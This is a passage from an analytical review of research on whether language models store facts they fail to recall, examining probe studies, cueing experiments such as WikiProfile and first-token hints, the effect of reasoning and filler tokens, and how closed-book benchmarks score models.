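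Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is itself fragile, but the model may instead have failed to decode the statement. Someone who can't make out a sentence full of typos has not forgotten the fact in it. On the simple statements, the model's own true-or-false judgements deteriorated faster than the probes did. The experiment shows that a probe's result for one wording, like an answer to one wording, is a poor basis for claims about the fact in general, but it does not show that the fact disappears when the wording changes.

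*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) illustrates how much a result can depend on the baseline. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues used 50 questions to find the direction inside the model from wrong answers to right ones, then picked the option that lay furthest along it. On a set of school science questions, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 80% this way, compared with 48% for picking the option whose text had the highest length-adjusted probability. This baseline scored each option separately, whereas a normal multiple-choice test shows the model all the options together.

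The method did not help when the model generated the candidate answers itself. Choosing among five generated answers to each trivia question gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% from greedy decoding. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the result to a format mismatch, since they found the direction using short answers, while the generated answers varied in length and were often full sentences. They did not test whether a direction found from answers in the same format would do better.

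### A 53-point gap in medical triage

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap than any of these. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to recommend what to do about 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. It flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from benign messages with an AUROC of 0.982. The paper subtracts the 45% from the AUROC, expressed as a percentage, and calls the result a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

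The subtraction mixes two measures. The 45% is the model's sensitivity, the share of hazards it flags at one threshold. An AUROC covers all thresholds, so a model could rank the messages well and still miss most hazards because its threshold is badly placed, as it was for the model that always answered YES.

For a fairer comparison, one can treat the model's answers as a score with only two values. The AUROC is then

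AUROC = (share of hazards flagged + share of benign cases not flagged) ÷ 2

The model left 84.4% of benign cases unflagged, so its AUROC is about 0.65. That is far below 0.982, but the comparison may still understate the model's performance, because its output probabilities might rank the messages better than its final answers do.

A probe could also score well above chance on this dataset without detecting hazards. A physician wrote half of the messages for the study, and the rest were real ones from patients on Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases, so a probe that only recognised which messages the physician had written would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

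This imbalance raises the AUROC of the model's own answers. The same formula gives 0.57 for the physician's messages and 0.58 for the real ones, compared with 0.65 for the whole set. The overall figure is higher because the physician's messages were more often hazardous and the model flagged them more often, whether they were hazardous or not.

Basu and colleagues do not give the probe's AUROC for each half, but its overall accuracy allows a rough check. At its best layer the probe classified 96.25% of the 400 messages correctly, making 15 errors. A probe that only recognised the source would have made 80. Even if all 15 errors were among the physician's 200 messages, the probe classified 92.5% of those correctly, compared with 66% for calling every one a hazard, so it did more than recognise the source. We can tell almost nothing about its performance on the real messages, because only 12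 of them were hazardous and the probe could have missed all 12.

It is less clear that the probe found anything the model had worked out. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer measured, before the model had done most of its processing. The probe read an average over all the words in the message, which at that layer mainly reflects which words the message contains. A classifier trained on physicians' labels may be able to recognise most hazards just from words for drugs, symptoms and emergencies. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the text, like the one Villuri and colleagues used, would show how much the hidden states add.

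The low sensitivity is partly due to grading. A program searched each response for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed third-person recommendations such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined list of phrases, the model's measured sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%. The hazards also included 37 cases about privacy or missed prescriptions, where a sensible reply might not recommend urgent care.

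### Four attempts to correct the model

Basu and colleagues also tried to use the internal information to improve the model's answers. They tested four kinds of intervention, one of them on a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through thousands of labelled medical concepts. The table shows the best result for the two interventions that push activations along a direction, and the main result for the other two.

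| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Setting 20 hazard-related features in Qwen to their average for detected hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Pushing Qwen's layer 22 towards the average for detected hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | None reported |
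| Pushing Qwen's layer 23 in the same way, at higher strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | 3 corrected, 9 lost (at half the strength) |

The features in the second row came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many components. It found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 had no effect on any classification. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the change could also have been too weak to affect the classifications.

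Only strong pushes at layers 22 and 23 corrected more hazards than they lost. The best results needed strengths of 5 and 10, and at a strength of 1 the pushes at these layers corrected as many hazards as they lost. Basu and colleagues conclude that a model can encode nearly perfect knowledge of a task even when current methods cannot turn that knowledge into reliable answers.

Both pushes followed the direction that separates hazards the model had detected from hazards it had missed, while the probe had learned the direction that separates hazardous messages from benign ones. At layer 23, the cosine similarity between these two directions was 0.50, where 1 would mean they were the same. Neither push followed the probe's direction, so their failure is weak evidence that the model could not have used the information in that direction.

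The successes are weak evidence too. The researchers calculated the direction from the same missed and detected hazards on which they then tested it. They also counted the previously detected hazards that the push made the model miss, but not the benign messages that it turned into false alarms. A push that only made the model more likely to recommend a doctor would correct some misses and cause few new ones, without making the model any better at telling hazardous messages from benign ones.

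### Interventions that do change answers

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gives a cleaner example of information that a model encodes but does not use. A prompt can list ordinary words in an order that follows a random walk around a grid, without mentioning the grid. As the list gets longer, the model's hidden states for the words come to reflect the words' positions on the grid. Open-weight models often failed simple tasks that depended on such a structure, even when their hidden states encoded it. Gaps in the training data cannot explain these failures, because the information comes entirely from the prompt. That also makes the result only indirectly relevant to facts stored in the weights.

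Other interventions have made models' answers agree more often with the probe's output. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) shifted the part of the hidden state that determines the model's choice to agree with the part from which a probe reads the right option. This improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the adjustment partly carried over to datasets it had not been fitted on.

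Adjusting the hidden state gives better evidence than a probe's score alone, because it shows that the later layers can act on the adjusted state. But the adjustment writes the probe's prediction into the part of the hidden state that determines the answer. The model's answers would improve in the same way if the probe had computed the right option itself instead of reading it from the model. So the intervention can't show that the model had the knowledge, and controls on the probe are still needed for that.

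Open questions are a better test than questions with two or four options, where a small push can be enough to supply the answer. A direction that is the same for every question can't contain the name of a club in Manchester. If pushing a model along a general correctness direction changed its answer from "Manchester Academy" to "the Boardwalk", the name would have to come from the model's weights. The push would have removed an obstacle without supplying the fact, as a fair test of a masked disposition requires. A researcher would still need to try random pushes of the same size, since any disturbance makes a model's answers more varied and will sometimes produce a right one by luck.

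### What a probe result needs

A probe's success is evidence that a model has a fact only if the probe beats classifiers given only the text and is tested on people or things absent from the probe's training data. It should also succeed when correctness conflicts with other properties it might be detecting. For closed-book questions, the test should therefore include wrong answers that the model confidently endorses and wrong answers that come from strong associations. Results for each kind should be reported separately, because a high average over all errors can hide failure on both.

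Interventions can test whether the model uses the information. Deleting the signal tests whether the model normally relies on it, while strengthening it tests whether the model could use it. If a fact never affects the model's answers, deleting its signal would not change them, but strengthening the signal might still bring the fact out. Someone worried about what a determined user could extract would care about the second result. Either test should act on the same direction that the probe reads, include only questions that were not used to find that direction, and count the right answers that it spoils as well as the wrong ones that it corrects.

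Gekhman and colleagues' experiment meets most of the conditions on the probe, though nobody has checked the probe's outputs separately for associated errors or confident misjudgements. The experiment did not include an intervention. They used the probe to choose among sampled answers, but this did not change the model's own computation. An intervention would be most informative on the 9% of questions for which the probe ranked the right answer first but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. If pushing the model's internal state along the probe's direction made it produce some of those answers without being given them, and random pushes did not, that would show the model can use those facts. If no push ever did, the probe might only detect the right answer when it is supplied.

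## Can answers alone separate facts never stored from facts not recalled?

Most outsiders cannot see the hidden states of the leading models, just as psychologists in the 1960s could not see people's memories. Those psychologists distinguished stored memories from lost ones by changing the test conditions. Researchers have recently done the same with language models by giving them the passage a fact comes from or the first token of the answer, or by letting them write before answering.

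### Category names as cues

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. Each student heard a list of 12, 24 or 48 words once. Each category's name came before its words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". The students then wrote down as many words as they could. Half had answer sheets with the category names, and the other half had only numbered lines.

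Students given the category names recalled more words from each of the nine lists, although the difference on one list could have been due to chance. The largest difference was on a list of 48 words in 48 categories, where the names raised recall from about 16 words to about 36. Both groups had heard the same recording without knowing how the test would work, so many students must have had words in memory that they could not recall unaided. Tulving and Pearlstone described such words as available but not accessible.

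A student who sees "weapons" might write "bomb" as a guess. To estimate how often this happened, Tulving and Pearlstone used data on how often people name each word when they hear its category. On one 24-word list, students who saw the category names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. If those extra words had all been guesses, about 0.16 of them would have been correct, but the students who saw the names got 1.7 more words correct.

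They chose cues over a recognition test because a recognition test shows the whole word, and they wanted to know whether students had stored enough to produce it themselves. Recognition tests can also miss memories. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they had recalled them perfectly twice. They then failed to identify about 10% of the pairs' second words in a recognition test.

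The psychologists knew what the students had heard, but outsiders testing a language model usually don't know whether a fact was in its training data. When a cue brings out the right answer, testers therefore have to treat that answer as evidence that the model stored the fact at all, which makes it more important to rule out guessing.

### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues used the original passage as the cue. They built a test called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

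Two prompts test whether a model encodes the fact. The first gives the article's text up to where Paterson's name appears, and the model has to continue it. The second keeps the text but replaces the unfinished last sentence with a question about the bassist's name, because models trained for conversation do not always continue a passage as expected. The model has to answer both without reasoning.

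Four more questions test whether the model knows the fact without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and one phrased more naturally. Two reversed questions name Paterson and ask for the band. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Calderon and colleagues drew eight answers to each question and calculated a grade:

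grade = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

They left out answers that were only partly right or that nobody could grade. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and it knows the fact if it passes all four of the others. These criteria sort the facts into five profiles:

- **Direct recall:** the model encodes the fact and knows it without reasoning.
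- **Recall with reasoning:** the model encodes the fact but knows it only when it can reason first.
- **Recall failure:** the model encodes the fact but does not know it even with reasoning.
- **Encoding failure:** the model neither encodes nor knows the fact.
- **Inference without encoding:** the model fails both encoding questions but knows the fact with reasoning, perhaps because it worked out the answer from other facts.

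The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
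| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Calderon and colleagues report that leading models encode 95–98% of the facts. This is true of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5.2 encodes only 92.1%. The share of facts that leading models fail to recall directly is given as 25–33% in one passage of the paper and 26–34% in another. The detailed results support the second range, since the two middle profiles add up to 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. With reasoning, these shares fall to 11% and 12%. GPT-5.2 is again outside these ranges, at 35.5% without reasoning and 17.6% with it.

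Within the Gemma family, larger models encode far more facts. The share of facts that they encode but never recall also rises, from 13.0% in the smallest model to 31.6% in the largest.

### One success against four

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions asked with a passage, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions asked without the passage. This difference in scoring explains part of the gap between the two rates. Suppose a model passes each of the four questions 92% of the time and its failures are independent. It would know 0.92⁴, or 72%, of the facts, which matches the figure for Gemini 3 Pro. If it passed each encoding question only 86% of the time, it would fail both for 2% of the facts and so encode 98%. The model would seem unable to recall about a quarter of the facts it encodes, even though it does better on each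 question without the passage than on each question with it.

Failures on questions about the same fact are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. GPT-5's results give some idea of its size. Of every 100 facts GPT-5 encodes, it knows about 65 without reasoning, but it passes both direct questions for about 83. So of the 35 facts it doesn't know without reasoning, about 18 fail only on the reversed questions.

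For the other 17, GPT-5 fails at least one of the two direct questions. If it always failed both, it would fail each question for 17% of encoded facts. If it never failed both, the average would be about 9%. A tester who asked one direct question about each encoded fact would therefore find a gap of between about 9% and 17%, which is real but much smaller than the 35% that results from requiring four passes.

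People also seem more forgetful when they have to succeed repeatedly. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which Tulving had people study a list of words and try to recall it three times in a row. They recalled only about 50% of the words all three times. A word that someone recalls once and then misses was stored, so counting only the words recalled every time measures how reliable recall is. Likewise, the WikiProfile criterion for knowing a fact is a reasonable measure of reliability. It misleads only if someone reads the difference between 98% and 72% as the effect of removing the passage.

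The second encoding question allows a fairer comparison because it is nearly identical to the first direct question, except that the passage comes before it. Comparing how often a model passes each question, with one attempt at each, would isolate the passage's effect. Calderon and colleagues already have the answers needed for this comparison.

Other scoring choices matter less. Encoding stayed nearly complete in the leading models when the pass mark was raised from 0.5 to 0.99, which requires every gradable answer to be right. So their success with the passage does not depend on a few lucky samples. Average scores did not differ significantly between Wikipedia's wording and natural wording in any of 104 comparisons. However, a model could have the same average for both wordings while failing on different facts in each, and the four-question rule would then deny it credit for both sets of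 facts.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

WikiProfile passages have a median length of 100 words, and a model might use one to work out a missing word without having learned the fact. To reduce this risk, Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose answers that a reader could not guess from the preceding text. For example, its instructions ruled out "South Africa" as the place where an airline based in Johannesburg operates. Further checks by the same model kept only 12,031 of 33,709 candidate answers. The researchers also excluded reasoning from the encoding questions, which makes it harder for a model to derive an answer in several steps.

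These precautions rely on a language model to classify what is guessable, and some of its instructions were lenient. One passage they gave as a suitable example says that the Panathenaic Stadium in Athens hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the first modern Olympics. A model could supply "first modern Olympics" if it knew only that Athens had hosted them. The manual check would probably have missed such cases because the researchers concentrated on facts for which four leading models all failed the same question, which is a good way to find faulty questions but not passages that make the answer too easy.

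Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, encodes 14.3% of the facts by this measure but directly recalls only 0.9%. It may have stored many facts that it cannot recall, but a model that correctly guessed one answer in seven from the passage would produce the same pattern.

Guessing is a much less plausible explanation for the leading models. If Gemini 3 Pro had stored only the 72.4% of facts it knows without reasoning, it would have to guess about 93% of the rest correctly from the passage to reach 98.1% on the encoding questions. Even if it could guess half of the facts it had not stored, a score of 98.1% would mean it had stored about 96%. The claim that this model stores nearly all of the facts is therefore safer than any particular figure for how many it fails to recall.

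A direct check would be to build a test like WikiProfile from Wikipedia articles about events after a model's training ended. The model cannot have stored these facts, so its success rate with the passages would show how often the passages give the answer away. Tulving and Pearlstone used data on word associations for the same purpose.

The high encoding rates also apply only to the kind of fact tested. Opening paragraphs on Wikipedia contain relatively prominent facts, and developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training data. A model that encodes 98% of these facts may encode far fewer from specialist manuals or local newspapers.

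### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Calderon and colleagues argue that the leading models have stored most rare facts but have trouble recalling them, whereas earlier researchers had mostly taken poor results on rare facts as a sign that models had not stored them.

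The results suggest that most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on rare facts are failures of recall. Out of 100 rare facts, the model does not encode about 5 or 6, and encodes another 35 without directly recalling them. But this doesn't show that rarity harms recall more than storage. The encoding questions are so easy for this model that the gap between its scores on rare and popular facts can't be large. Rare facts are 11 times as likely as popular ones to fail the encoding test (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as likely to fail the recall test (36.7% against 15.4%).

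### Reversed questions

A model that learns from text that A is B may fail when asked which thing is B. Researchers call this the reversal curse. It makes sense given how models learn. The Wikipedia article names the band Love and Money before its bassist, Paterson, so training on it gives a model practice in predicting the bassist from the band, but not the reverse.

The reversal curse appears in WikiProfile for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reversed questions for 74.0%. The difference nearly disappeared in the multiple-choice versions, where reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have stored the link in both directions and that the curse is a failure of recall.

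That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question using only the forward link. One such question asks which band Paterson formed with members of Friends Again, and offers Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. With "Love and Money" in the prompt, a model can go from the band to its bassist and match the name to the question. The *Inside-Out* experiment had the same difficulty, because researchers added the right answer by hand before the probe scored it.

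The encoding questions can't settle this either, because they also go from the band to the bassist. Nobody tested whether the models could complete a passage that names Paterson before the band. If a model stores only the link from band to bassist, it gets the reversed question wrong because the reverse link is missing from its weights, even though WikiProfile counts the fact as encoded. This could be true of about half the facts that GPT-5 encodes but does not directly recall, because it fails on those only when the question is reversed.

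Whether such a model has stored "the fact" depends on what counts as one fact. For a person, knowing that Paterson formed Love and Money seems to be the same as knowing that Love and Money was formed by Paterson. In a language model, these may be two links, learned separately from sentences in different orders. A test could look for the link from Paterson to the band by using a passage that mentions him first, perhaps from an article about him, and stopping just before the band's name.

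### The first token of the answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a single token as the cue, rather than a whole passage. They compare a model's wrong answer to the state in which someone cannot produce a word until they hear its first sound. They asked 16 open-weight models, with between 270 million and 72 billion weights, questions from three English datasets. For each question, they then began the model's response with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. They counted only questions whose right answer had at least two tokens, since the cue would otherwise have been the whole answer.

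Depending on the model, the token corrected between 22% and 49% of errors, and it corrected more than 40% in 13 of the 16 models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share that one token could correct did not fall. In the invented example of the band's first show, greedy decoding chose "Manchester" instead of a token such as "Board", which would have led to the right answer, the Boardwalk.

The first token of an answer can also help a model that doesn't know the answer. As Sok and colleagues note, someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. Some of the improvement probably came from such hints, since longer first tokens helped more than shorter ones, although even one-character tokens helped. Wrong tokens made the models less accurate, and a generic opening such as "my answer is" made almost no difference. These comparisons show that the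 token has to be correct, but not whether it helps the model guess or recall a stored fact, since both would require the correct token.

For about two-fifths of the errors in the two Llama models examined most closely, the right start was already among the model's likely first tokens, meaning those that made up 95% of the probability. In these cases, the cue only helped the model choose among those tokens. For the other errors, the right start was not among them, yet the cue still corrected 40% of these errors in the 8-billion-weight model and 45% in the 70-billion-weight one.

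Sok and colleagues designed a control for these harder questions. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about places, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's answer. For example, a model asked where the 1900 Olympics were held might have to continue from "P" for Paris and then from "L" for London. Each token was right for one question and wrong for the other, so a token that is always easy to continue could not distort the result. In the comparison they report, the model had given the right and wrong first tokens similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7.

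The models changed their original answer about as often when given the start of a wrong answer as when given the start of the right one, so a change did not show that they recognized the right answer. But they continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, depending on the model, compared with the 50% expected if the start were only a hint. They therefore had some information about the right answer beyond its type and the probability of its first token.

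This evidence is statistical and fairly modest. If a model recognised the right start in some cases and chose at random in the rest, a preference of 60% to 67% would mean it recognised the start in only 20% to 33% of cases. Even in those cases, it may have had only partial knowledge. A model that knows the answer is a French city, but not which one, would also be more confident after "P" than after "L". Matching answers by narrower types, such as cities with cities, lowered the preference only slightly in one Llama model, from 72% to 69% of pairs, so crude differences in type explain little of the preference.

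Sok and colleagues also looked for signs that the corrected errors concerned encoded facts. They had models reason before answering and drew 16 samples. In the smaller Llama model, at least one sample was right for 77% of the errors that the token had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. They describe this as Calderon and colleagues' criterion for encoding, but Calderon and colleagues tested encoding without reasoning, because reasoning can produce an answer that is not stored. One right answer out of 16 may also be a lucky guess. The results show that the token and repeated sampling with reasoning tend to help on the same questions, which could also happen if those questions were easier.

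The models rarely found the right start by themselves. When Sok and colleagues had the smaller Llama model try 36 possible first characters and choose the answer it was most confident in, it did little better. The candidates included a right answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start. A model can therefore fail to give a stored fact because it favours a wrong answer, even when it can complete the fact from a single token.

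### Why reasoning helps with single facts

Supplying the passage or the first token requires already having the answer, but reasoning needs no outside help. In WikiProfile, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know, and fewer than 20% of the facts they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning mainly helps models recall what they stored.

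The comparison favours encoded facts, though. A model that encodes a fact may have failed just one of the four recall questions by a single answer, so a slight improvement is enough for the fact to count as known. A model that can't produce the answer even with the passage is likely to have failed all four questions badly. The consistency of the answers is better evidence. If reasoning only made answers more varied, a model would give a right one more often but not reliably. Instead, the reasoning-trained models became more likely to answer the same question correctly nearly every time. The Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, became less consistent.

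Reasoning helps even with a question like "Where did Oasis play their first show?", which is odd because there are no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning mode they could turn on and off. They tested the models on SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 simple questions from the EntityQuestions dataset. Reasoning raised the chance that at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right. It did not help significantly more on the complex questions in SimpleQA Verified than on the simple ones, so breaking a question into parts was probably not the main benefit.

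One way reasoning might help is by adding computation, since each token produces another set of hidden states that the model can use when it answers. To test whether this alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original.

This filler contains no facts, but it raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, and on EntityQuestions from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so having reasoning mode on does not fully explain the gain. In one example, the model was asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 both without reasoning and with one sentence of filler, but gave the right year, 2018, after the long filler. On SimpleQA Verified, results improved with more filler up to about 2,000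 tokens and then got worse.

The filler result is unusually good evidence of a recall failure. The main worry with passages and first tokens is that they might hint at the answer or supply a related fact, and the repeated sentence can't do either. More computation could still improve a guess, because the model might combine other things it has stored, but it is hard to see what it could combine to guess a date like Pennington's.

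Related facts also help. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed statements that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with its reasoning turned off. This list worked much better than meaningless text of the same length. They call the effect factual priming, after the way thinking of one concept helps people recall related ones.

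In their example, the model has to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answers "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it lists the kings in order and correctly answers Birendra. It also gives that answer with reasoning turned off when it is given a list of the earlier kings. But the model may not have stored the fact in the question. It may have stored the order of the kings without any direct link between Birendra and the number ten, and worked out the answer by counting.

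The lists may also have contained clues. Gekhman and colleagues removed statements that linked the answer to the question but kept other mentions of the answer, because a model may produce a name while trying to recall the answer without having settled on that name. If the right name is in the list, the model only has to pick it out, which is closer to recognition than to recall.

The relative importance of the two effects depends on the measure. When one right answer among many samples was enough, filler fell well short of real reasoning, while the short lists of facts recovered most of the gain. For single answers, the filler seems to have contributed more. In a related analysis, the same model, reasoning normally, correctly answered 27.9% of questions in SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% in EntityQuestions. If these figures are comparable with the others, filler accounted for at least three-quarters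 of the improvement.

### Invented facts along the way

A model that generates related facts to help it recall an answer can also generate false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 samples of reasoning for each question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the answers were right when every checked fact was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

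Much of this difference could arise because hard questions produce both invented facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question. Those with a false fact still tended to end in a wrong answer more often, but the difference was smaller than in the overall figures. This doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because a sample that starts from a mistaken idea may produce both.

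So reasoning can hide knowledge from a tester as well as reveal it. The model may have stored the right answer but reached a different one by reasoning. The WikiProfile figures for knowledge "with or without reasoning" allow for this by counting a fact as known if the model knows it in either mode. Calderon and colleagues note that these figures therefore slightly overstate how well a model does when reasoning is always on.

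### Training a model to recall

How much reasoning recovers also depends on how well a model has learned to use it. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly improved recall in four models that already reasoned by default, but did not reliably help with mathematics. Ma and Hewitt suggest that developers had trained these models to reason well about mathematics and code but not about their stored facts.

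They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by letting it reason about trivia questions and rewarding it for right answers. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new questions from the same dataset, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on a separate set of questions that people had typed into Google. Because the model was trained on different questions, it probably did not learn most of these extra answers during training. That suggests it had already stored them, or at least enough to make a better guess. Ma and Hewitt found little sign of deeper reasoning, and the trained model often just stated the right answer sooner.

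On SimpleQA, a much harder set of questions, the score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance. The model may not have stored most of those facts, or it may have stored them in a form that this training did not help it recall.

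## What does recall accuracy show about capability?

Ma and Hewitt's results suggest that training can improve recall. If so, a closed-book score depends on both how many facts a model stores and how well it recalls them. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score.

### What two current tests measure

The questions in SimpleQA Verified are deliberately hard. Haas and colleagues discarded questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered correctly, and when choosing between similar questions, they preferred ones that all three got wrong. They then tested 13 models with standard settings, without search or other tools. The scores include both models that reason before answering, such as o3, and models that do not, such as GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 55.3% of answers correct. With tools, models got nearly every question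 right. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for the next model, Gemini 3 Pro.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe four tests, one of which has 2,104 closed-book questions. They chose topics that interest many users, with questions such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. They kept a question only if Wikipedia contains the answer, since developers probably train on Wikipedia, and only if five open-weight models had all answered it wrongly. The main score is the percentage of right answers, so declining to answer gets no more credit than answering wrongly. The table gives results without search for six of the 15 models.

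| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 22.2 | 1.4 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 13.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 55.5 | 14.0 |
| o4-mini | 20.4 | 69.1 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.6 |

GPT-5 mini has a lower main score than o4-mini, but it gave about one wrong answer for each right one, while o4-mini gave more than three. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones would put GPT-5 mini far ahead.

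*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of 6,000 questions, penalises wrong answers. Its scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. When the test came out, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Penalising wrong answers can also change which version of a model ranks higher. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 that this model declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers, but also more wrong ones, and that its net score is slightly lower.

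The harmonic mean that Haas and colleagues use can hide such differences. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 28.3 and 28.2 on SimpleQA Verified, but Claude attempted 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, while Gemini attempted 96.9% and got 28.7% of those right.

Testers can reduce the problem by asking models to guess. The research organisation Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified itself, and in August 2026 it began telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and to give their best guess. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Among the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch AI then retired its old scores.

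### Three uses of a score

The least demanding use of a score is to predict how often a model will answer correctly in the same conditions, which requires no view about what the weights contain. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 the highest score to date on its AA-Omniscience benchmark, although another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place on 9% of the questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The score is still a fair prediction for a customer who gets the same combination of models.

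But the prediction requires the test questions to resemble the ones people will ask. FACTS has about 2,000 questions, enough to measure a model's accuracy on similar questions to within about two points. Accuracy on everyday questions is probably higher, because Cheng and colleagues threw out every question that any of the five open-weight models could answer.

Recall accuracy also depends on which topics a test covers. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) traced the original SimpleQA's many questions about Colombian municipalities to a single contributor. Without its questions about Colombia, only 5.4% of the set was about countries in the Global South. Haas and colleagues removed the near-duplicates but added no new questions, so their test is a poor guide to how well a model will answer users who ask mostly about Kenya or Bangladesh.

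Comparing how much two models store requires a further assumption, that they recall about the same share of what they store. If guessing plays no part,

score = share of facts stored × share of stored facts recalled

Suppose model A stores 95% of the facts on a test and recalls 70% of those, while model B stores 80% and recalls 90%. B scores higher, 72% to 66.5%, although A stores more of the facts.

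The order reverses because B recalls 1.29 times as large a share of its stored facts as A does, while A stores only 1.19 times as many facts as B. The closer two models are in storage, the smaller the difference in recall needed to reverse their order. If one model stores 98% of the facts and another 95%, recall rates of 72% and 75% are enough to put the second ahead. This matters in practice for leading models, since the ones that Calderon and colleagues tested encode nearly all the facts in WikiProfile.

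We can also use a score to judge what a model could do with better prompts or more training. A is better for this purpose, because perfect recall would take it to 95%, while B could reach only 80% without learning new facts. A developer choosing a model to improve might therefore pick A, even though B is the better choice for use today.

Scores alone do not show whether a model stores facts that it failed to recall. A model that scores 66.5% could store only those facts and recall them all, in which case no prompt could improve its score. Treating a score as the limit of what a model can do assumes that the test already drew out the model's best performance. Anyone who expects a higher score needs separate evidence that the model stores the missing facts and that some method can bring them out.

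### From recall to the size of a model

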